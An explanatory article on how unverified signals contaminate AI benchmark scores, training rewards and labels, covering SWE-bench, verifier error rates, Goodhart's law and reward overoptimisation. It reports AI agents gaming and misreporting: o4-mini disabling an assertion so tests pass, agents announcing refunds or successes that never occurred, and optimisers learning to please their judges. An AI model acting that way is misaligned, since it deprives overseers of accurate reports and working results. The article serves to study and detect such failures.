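# Metric contamination in AI evaluation: how unverified signals enter rewards, denominators and training labels

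## From a run to a score, a reward and a label

When a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor and a command line, the surrounding software saves the model's messages, the commands it ran, the files it changed and usually some verdict on the attempt. AI developers use these records to compute benchmark scores and train later models. Both uses depend on knowing which attempts succeeded, but the records mix conclusive evidence of this with weaker evidence.

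Metric contamination occurs when an unverified or intermediate signal enters a quantity that people read, or that a training algorithm optimises, as if it were a verified outcome. The phrase is not a settled technical term, and much of the relevant research uses other names, such as reward hacking, label noise and leakage. A verified outcome is a result established by a check that does not rely on the agent's own account, such as a test run or a measurement of the world. A proxy signal tends to accompany the outcome of interest but is not that outcome. An agent's self-report, its statement about what it did or achieved, is a proxy signal because agents sometimes report success falsely.

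### A bug fix and its record

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an example in November 2025 in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug in an open-source library. An assertion, a line of code that halts the program if a condition does not hold, failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. The model instead turned the assertion into a comment so that it no longer ran, and its submission passed the tests.

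By submitting a patch, the agent in effect claims that the work is done. Suppose it also ended with a message saying it had resolved the issue. The log would then contain two favourable entries, the message and the test result, even though the library still mishandled the overlapping keys.

The harness and the verifier sit between the agent and that log. The harness is the software that runs the agent on a task, records the run and passes the result to the verifier. The verifier is the program, person or model that decides whether the output is correct. A language model in this role is called a judge. In Harbor, a harness from the makers of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, a task is a directory containing a written instruction, a description of the software environment and a test script. NovaSky, the group behind the training library SkyRL, explains that this script also writes the reward.

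A verifier can err in two ways.

| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier accepts it** | true positive | false positive |
| **The verifier rejects it** | false negative | true negative |

The patch with the disabled assertion is a false positive. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel. A true reward $R^*$ goes in, 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and an observed reward $\tilde{R}$ of 1 or 0 comes out. In terms of the two rates, their result is

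$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,R^*.$$

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, a correct output receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference available for training is 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier. The model assumes that both rates are the same for every output. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers break this assumption, because some outputs contain phrases that fool them.

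Different verifiers also lean in different directions. Judges tend to accept too much: the earlier studies that Cai and colleagues cite found false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% when an answer merely opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference tend to reject too much, since they trip over an unusual format or an equivalent formula. In one mathematics dataset, over 38% of the answers that such a program had marked wrong were in fact right. (That figure is a share of the rejections, so it is not a false-negative rate, which would be a share of the correct answers. People mix the two up easily.)

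### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

The task that o4-mini passed came from a version of SWE-bench, probably the most familiar benchmark for coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from issues and pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. An issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed code change, which the project's maintainers may merge. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the human fix and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

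An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the human fix, but does not see the tests. After the agent submits a patch, the harness applies it and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch broke anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Claude 2, the best model in the original 2023 comparison, resolved 1.96%.

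Hiding the tests and restoring the test files before grading prevents the crudest forms of cheating. CAISI found that o4-mini had edited test files on eight tasks, but the edits had no effect. However, programmers wrote the tests to check a particular change, so they may not check much else. Only 40% of the original tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. In the rest, a single test checks whether the issue is fixed, so a patch can pass even if it gets wrong something that test doesn't cover.

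The best-known revision of SWE-bench dealt mostly with the opposite error, tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. For 61.1% of them, at least one reviewer flagged tests that might reject valid fixes. The full screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI thought was probably overzealous. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the resulting 500-task set, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The reviewers graded every task for vague descriptions and over-strict tests, but had only a free-text field for reporting tests that an agent could easily game. The screening therefore gives more assurance against false negatives than against false positives.

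Even the first promise held only in part. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently, 59.4% of which had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI picked those tasks because a model struggled with them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but these roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of its 500 tasks. OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers found that in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks the main fault was tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. An AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%, which suggests that false positives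 of this kind are hard even to count. The design has still spread widely. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions for Java, for several other languages and for issues that include images.

### Three uses of one record

The simplest use of a run is in a score, which is the number of successes divided by the number of runs or tasks (the denominator). CAISI found that on five of 498 tasks, o4-mini had passed with a patch that would clearly not work as a real fix. These passes add one percentage point to its score, or more if the search missed some cases, which CAISI acknowledges is possible. Two organisations can also report scores on the same benchmark using different sets of tasks, and so different denominators. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results over 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones that its own infrastructure can validate.

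The second use is as a reward. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks, then adjusts it to make high-reward attempts more likely. For several years, the reward for language models usually came from another model trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces that model with a verification function. An answer that passes the check gets a fixed reward, and any other answer gets none. The function can be a unit test, an answer checker or a theorem prover, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, and it usually gives the reward only after the whole attempt is over.

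A single reward of 1 or 0 means little until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which, according to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), became popular through the model DeepSeek-R1, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The algorithm samples a group of attempts, and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

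$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage pushes the model towards that attempt and a negative one pushes it away.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one bug and two are real fixes. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the formula gives each real fix an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the failures, such as a patch that disables an assertion, that patch rises to +1.29 and the two real fixes fall to +1.29, so training treats all three as equally good. The effect is worse on a bug that the model cannot yet fix. If the verifier correctly rejects all eight attempts, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If it wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets +2.65 and is the only one that training reinforces. In a group of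 64, the size that DeepSeekMath used, a lone false positive would get +7.9. A verifier with a low average FPR can therefore do considerable harm on the hardest tasks, where the group has no correct attempts to reinforce alongside the wrong one.

The record can also become a label. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of an input and a desired output, and teaches the model to reproduce the output. A label such as "correct fix" records someone's decision that an output is worth imitating. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, SWE-Llama, on 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other projects. For the benchmark, they required tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. For the training set, they also accepted pull requests that didn't touch any tests, because this gave them far more data. When a pull request came without tests, the label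 rests on the maintainers' decision to merge it, which is decent evidence but of a different kind than a test result.

The three uses often share one piece of software. Harbor's *Motivation* page reports that Terminal-Bench's developers were surprised to see people use the benchmark for reinforcement learning and for generating fine-tuning examples. Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* describes a single infrastructure that feeds both a public leaderboard and large collections of coding tasks. Sharing saves a lot of work, but it also means that one mistake in a test script can raise a score, trigger a reward and put a bad example into a training set.

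### Memorised answers are a different problem

"Contamination" in machine learning usually means that test questions or their answers appeared in a model's training data. SWE-bench has this problem too, since its tasks come from public code. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

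If a model recalls a reference fix word for word, the patch works, the tests pass as they should, and the entry "resolved" is true, but the score doesn't support a conclusion about the model's skill on new bugs. With the disabled assertion, the entry itself is false, and it would be false even for a bug reported yesterday. Fresh, unpublished tasks therefore rule out memorised answers but don't stop a verifier from accepting bad patches. CAISI also distinguishes training on the answers from finding them during the test, for instance on the internet. Finding them during the test is evaluation leakage, which can happen even when the task is newer than the model.

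### How a log field turns into an outcome

Even a wrong test verdict comes from something meant to judge the patch, but many log fields have no such purpose. Developers add them to see whether a run crashed, how far it got or what it cost, and their names can mislead later readers. The status field in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a harmless example. According to UK AISI's *Log Files* documentation, every log has this field, with values such as "started", "success" and "error". "Success" means that the evaluation ran to completion, even if the model answered every question wrongly. Scores are stored in other fields. The documentation is clear about this, but someone in a hurry who filters on the status field to build a training set of successful runs will collect every completed run, good or bad.

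*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described the general pattern from experience at Google. A model writes its predictions to files or logs, and other systems later start to read them. The paper calls these systems undeclared consumers. No one decides that the predictions are fit for their new purpose, and the people who maintain the original system don't know about it. According to the paper, engineers "will naturally use the most convenient signal at hand" when there are no barriers, especially close to a deadline. The paper also criticizes the practice of passing bare numbers between systems, with no information about where they came from or how they should be used. A value of 0.8 in a log might be the share of tests that passed, a judge's confidence or the agent's own estimate of its progress.

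The borrowed field matters more when it is used in training. Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the world. An agent whose past runs supply its next training set is in a direct loop. If those runs are filtered by a progress field, the next model will score higher on progress whether or not it fixes more bugs, and a dashboard that uses the same field will show an improvement. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it, then applies to a number that nobody chose as a measure. Hidden loops are harder to spot. For example, one team might tune a judge on the agent's accepted runs while another trains the agent on the judge's verdicts, each treating the other's output as fixed.

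In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a faulty scoring path can produce a misleading score without any deception or other strategic behaviour by the agent. They separate scoring, which assigns credit, from verification, which supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way.

Statisticians and data miners much earlier identified a related problem called target leakage, in which information about the answer gets into a model's inputs. For example, a model that predicts which patients have pneumonia will appear very accurate if one of its inputs records whether the patient received treatment for pneumonia. It will be useless for diagnosis, because nobody has prescribed treatment at that point. Shachar Kaufman and colleagues formalized the problem in 2012, and in 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan documented various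 kinds of leakage in published research from 17 scientific fields. Metric contamination differs in that something other than the answer is recorded as the answer, but both problems often arise because somebody used a column of data without asking how and when its values were produced. Kaufman and colleagues proposed tagging each piece of data with its legitimate uses when it is collected, and the same could be done in an agent's log.

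## Goodhart's law and the four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) proposes four mechanisms to explain why. In its setup, someone cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and either selects the options that do well on the metric or intervenes to raise it.

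| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in an evaluation pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | A noisy judge picks the best of many answers |
| Extremal | Selection leads to a region where the old link between score and goal no longer holds | A judge scores answers unlike any that its developers tested it on |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal | An agent advances a progress counter without making progress |
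| Adversarial | An agent with aims of its own exploits the score | An agent writes to please its grader |

### Picking a winner from noisy scores

Suppose a developer generates 100 candidate patches for a bug and a judge scores each one. Let $V$ be a patch's true value and $U$ its score, with

$$U = V + X,$$

where the error $X$ is independent of $V$, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). This judge is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all patches. Because $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, a given total offers no hint as to which contributed more. On average each accounts for half:

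$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The patch scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41 and the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. On average, half of this, about 1.77, is true value and the other half is luck.

| Number of candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value of the best candidate |
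|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

This example involves no training and no agent trying to fool anyone. The errors cancel out over all 100 patches, but the winner was chosen partly because its error was favourable, and the winning error tends to be more favourable when there are more candidates. Choosing the top-scoring patch is still right, since it is far better than an average patch, but reporting 3.55 as its quality is a mistake. A second judge with independent errors would give the same patch 1.77 on average.

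*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors: the share of a high score that reflects true value is $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. If the true value has mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has three times that variance, the top-scoring patch out of 100 scores about 5.0 but has a true value of about 1.25. A noisier judge therefore picks a worse patch and gives it a higher score.

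The same thing happens on leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model in March 2025. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so noise could easily explain the 17-point gap, but a developer allowed to publish only the better result would benefit from it. Singh and colleagues also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been identical, and if those margins of error are 95% intervals, the best would on average have scored some 20 points above its true level. Meta's variants presumably differed, in which case part of any gain from choosing among them was real.

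Real judges can be much noisier than the one in the example. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get poor answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. In the normal model this share equals the correlation between score and true value, so a correlation of 0.27 would predict 27%, fairly close to the observed 21%.

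Part of the trouble was that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and two thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21% with separate scores on the same pairs. (The sample included some deliberately easy pairs, which raised the overall figures.)

### Rare but very large errors

When a judge's errors are normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected value, but other kinds of error can break that rule. Suppose a judge is perfect except that one patch in a hundred happens to contain a phrase that adds 10 points to its score. With 10 candidates, the top-scoring patch has an average true value of 1.39, close to the 1.54 that a perfect judge would achieve. That average peaks at about 1.54 with 25 candidates and falls to 1.09 with 100, because there is then a 63% chance that at least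 one patch contains the phrase, and such a patch wins almost regardless of its quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the extreme version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Under a normal distribution, two errors of moderate size are likelier than one enormous one, so a very high total usually contains a good deal of both $V$ and $X$. Under a heavy-tailed one, a single enormous error is the easiest way to reach a high total. Kwa and colleagues proved that if $X$ is independent of $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

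$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

As the threshold $t$ rises, the selected outputs end up no better on average than unselected ones. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, their average true value instead grows without bound. "Catastrophic" here means that selection loses everything it had gained, which is the worst it can do when errors are independent.

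The result also weakens a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a model during training for drifting from its starting version. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same outputs. But when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by very rarely producing an output with an enormous reward.

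Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards behave like this by examining two open reward models (models trained to predict human preferences). The score distributions were consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring strings found some, but the base model was so unlikely to produce them that exploiting them would have required a large KL divergence for little reward. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only two fairly small models, and the study measured the scores rather than the errors in them.

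In practice, errors also depend on what the judge is reading, so the independence assumption is doubtful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. It finds that dependence does not change the kind of effect when both the goal and the error have light tails, but it constructs a case with a heavy-tailed error in which further optimisation does harm.

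A pass/fail reward can't be heavy-tailed, because it has a maximum, and Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case. But a cap may not help much, as the judge with the 10-point phrase shows. Its error also has a maximum, yet choosing from 100 or 200 candidates still gives a worse patch than choosing from 25. The winner's true value starts to recover once there are a few hundred candidates, because several of them contain the phrase and the best of those wins.

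### A judge outside its tested range

In the extremal variant, optimisation changes which outputs the judge sees. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design range. Similarly, a judge might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length when the extra words no longer add anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

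The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ answers, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

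$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gold score is back where it started.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gold score's initial slope being lower than the proxy's to regressional error. They attribute the later decline mainly to extremal error, since normally distributed noise alone could not make the gold score fall. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping.

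Those experiments used GPT-3-era models, and later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the original study, which had not found a clean law for the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the most that optimisation can gain grows roughly as

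$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $M$ the number of comparisons behind the proxy. They tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold scores very well ($R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), although plain $\log M$ did almost as well (0.990). Either way, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. Under the square-root law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, more optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm.

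*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers language-model judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on validation data than judges that gave only the verdict. But when the judges were used as rewards, models trained with the verdict-only judges usually sustained higher quality, as rated by a separate gold evaluator. A developer who picked the judge with higher validation accuracy would often have picked the worse one for training.

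The 2022 and 2026 curves both use a model as the gold standard, so they miss any error that the gold model shares with its proxies, and may understate the problem.

### Movable counters and graders worth pleasing

Selecting past runs by a metric is different from intervening by rewarding it. Suppose an agent keeps a checklist and the log records how many items it has ticked. In old runs, agents that ticked more items probably solved more tasks, so filtering those runs by the counter would find better ones. Rewarding the counter changes why it rises, because ticking an item is easier than doing the work. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who alters test scores. More old logs would not reveal the problem, since the correlation in them is real.

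The adversarial variant involves another agent's aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Training an agent against a grader creates a similar incentive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser for agents that learned to imitate the judge's wording, which was an easier way to score than being precise. Nothing in its revision history had indicated that the judge was sensitive to keywords. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an exploited pass rate of 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline.

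Training can have the same effect on a model's style. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but in a comparison on 320 questions before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The trained model's answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

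Neither result requires the model to intend to deceive its grader. An optimiser that keeps whatever scores well will find a grader's weak spots even if it has no representation of the grader. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the grader deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### What it would take for a proxy to be unhackable

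A developer might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard a model optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

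$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

The agent that disabled an assertion to pass its tests could have fixed the bug (true reward 1, test reward 1), disabled the assertion (0 and 1) or given up (0 and 0). Among these three fixed behaviours the proxy is unhackable. The first two earn the same test reward, but switching between behaviours never raises the test reward while lowering the true reward. The proxy becomes hackable once agents can mix behaviours. An agent that fixes half its bugs and gives up on the rest earns 0.5 on both measures. If it switched to always disabling the assertion, its test reward would rise to 1 and its true reward would fall to 0.

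Skalse and colleagues proved that this is typical. Over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards must be constant, which makes the proxy useless. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove this limit. A non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of distinct policies, but training adjusts probabilities continuously, so it isn't restricted to such a set.

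In practice, then, almost any verifier that accepts some wrong outputs counts as hackable, even a very good one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues give a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether optimisation will leave the model worse than before.

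### Diagnosing a gap between score and quality

The four variants overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that they often occur together, and Gao and colleagues use a preference for long answers to illustrate both the extremal and the causal variants. The optimiser that copied its judge's wording fits at least three, because it moved outside the range where the judge was reliable, raised the score without improving the work, and exploited a grader. It is also debatable whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law. In the worked example, the expected true value is half the score at every level, so the score never becomes a worse guide.

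Some metric contamination involves no optimisation. If a script counts every completed run as a solved task, the success rate is wrong the first time anyone computes it, even if nobody has used it to select or train a model. This is measurement error, and optimising less will not fix it.

The distinctions are still useful for choosing a remedy. Suppose a team suspects that its patches are worse than their scores. It can check two samples by hand, one taken at random from all the patches and one from the top scorers. If the scores are equally inflated in both, the scoring method is faulty and needs repair. If the inflation is worse among the top scorers, selection is contributing, and the team should rescore them before reporting a number. The new scores must come from a different judge or new tests, because a judge that always gives the same patch the same score will repeat its error.

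During training, the team should also compare the judge's scores with actual quality on random outputs from successive versions of the model. If the gap widens from one version to the next, the model is moving towards outputs that the judge scores wrongly. The team can then stop training earlier or retrain the judge on current outputs. Identifying a movable counter takes no statistics, because the team only has to check whether the agent can change the counter without doing the work. If the agent can, the counter should not be in the reward, however well it predicted success in the past.

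When an agent adapts to its grader, the team can keep one check out of both training and selection so that nothing pushes the agent to satisfy it. The check loses some of this protection each time someone uses it to choose between models, because choosing the highest score on a noisy check partly rewards noise.

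## Agents' own reports and automatic summaries as evidence of success

An agent usually ends a run with a message describing what it did. The rest of the log may be very long, so people who supervise many agents tend to read little besides this message, or rely on a judge or dashboard to process it. If the agent writes "done" and the judge flags no problem, the run can enter the success rate as a solved task without anyone having looked at the work.

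### How often "done" is wrong

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' messages with outcomes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The benchmark's verifier checks the final state of the environment, such as a booking database. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with the agent announcing a completed action, for example a refund that was not recorded in the database. In 753 runs the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a human, and the other 361 were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by matching text patterns, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases.

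If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a completion message, a dashboard that counted every such message as a success would show a success rate of 88.7%, when the true rate was 82.5%. The overstatement would also vary by model. The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a ranking based on messages would favour the models that misreport most. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, the share was only 3%. The independent check may explain the lower share, but it is hard to be sure with one such domain and 15 cases.

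Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents finish by writing a status to a database. The status is the agent's own report, just as a chat message is, although it looks more like a measurement. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they still wrote "success" in 1,425 of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status (75.8%).

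### Judges that read and judges that check

A judge might see only the agent's final message, or the full transcript with the output of every command. It might also have access to the environment, where it can open files and query databases. A judge that sees only the message can't detect some failures, however capable it is.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk to measure this. In a correct run, the agent checks whether a customer is eligible before it issues a refund. If the agent skips the check and refunds the right amount, the customer gets the same reply. Mohammadi took correct runs, inserted one fault into each copy, and asked judges to flag the faulty ones. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults, depending on the type, in four types that left the reply unchanged. This looks like partial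 detection. But Mohammadi also compared each faulty run $\tau$ with the clean run $\tau_0$ that it came from:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\hat{y}(\tau) - \hat{y}(\tau_0)\big],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it does not. For these faults $\Delta$ was exactly zero, because the judge flagged the clean originals just as often. When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole run and told it to check each step, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

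That result comes from a tidy artificial setting, and a full transcript doesn't always help as much. Advani gave five models complete tau2-bench transcripts and asked whether the agent had finished the task. The best AUROC across five wordings of the question was 0.64. (AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Adding the official task specification didn't help. Regardless of the actual outcome, three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent admitted failure than when it closed confidently. If such a judge supplied the reward, an agent that had failed could expect a higher reward for claiming success.

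Advani attributes the poor scores to this confident language, but that can only be part of the explanation. Deleting the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and deleting everything the agent wrote raised it only to 0.61. The judges also seem to have had trouble telling from tool outputs whether the task was complete.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to the environment helps a judge. They collected 516 runs of search, data and office-software tasks. For the data and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the files or databases as the agent had left them, so that a judge could inspect them with tools. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3.

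Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but by less than 2 on one set of database tasks, perhaps because database commands already print much of the relevant evidence into the transcript. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini scored with them. A judge with tools still has to decide what to inspect and interpret what it finds, and even the better of the two tool-using judges was wrong fairly often.

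### When the evidence is outside the transcript

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a small pilot to examine what happens when an agent keeps working on the basis of its judge's verdicts, which none of these comparisons shows. An agent edited a website's signup pages to attract more signups, and a simulator computed how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up. The simulator based this number on whether the page had a clear button, the page's size, the number of signup steps and the length of the text. The agent could not access the simulator, so it could raise the number only by changing the pages.

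Park and Choi tested three evaluators that decided whether to keep or reject an agent's proposed changes. The first relied on the agent's own claim. The second was a stronger model that read the complete pages, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject by default and did not see the signup count. The third kept a change only if signups rose. Each evaluator was used in three runs of six cycles, with one proposed change per cycle, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but signups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

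| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Average final signups (from 33.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| Strong judge reading text | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| Measured signup count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because that evaluator applies the same test that decides whether a change was unhelpful. The second row is the informative one. In noisy-channel terms, the strong judge had an FPR of 0.40 and a TPR of 0.63, so a helpful change would earn only about 0.23 more reward on average than an unhelpful one. Both rates were 1 for the agent's own claims, so helpful and unhelpful changes would earn the same average reward, leaving no difference to learn from.

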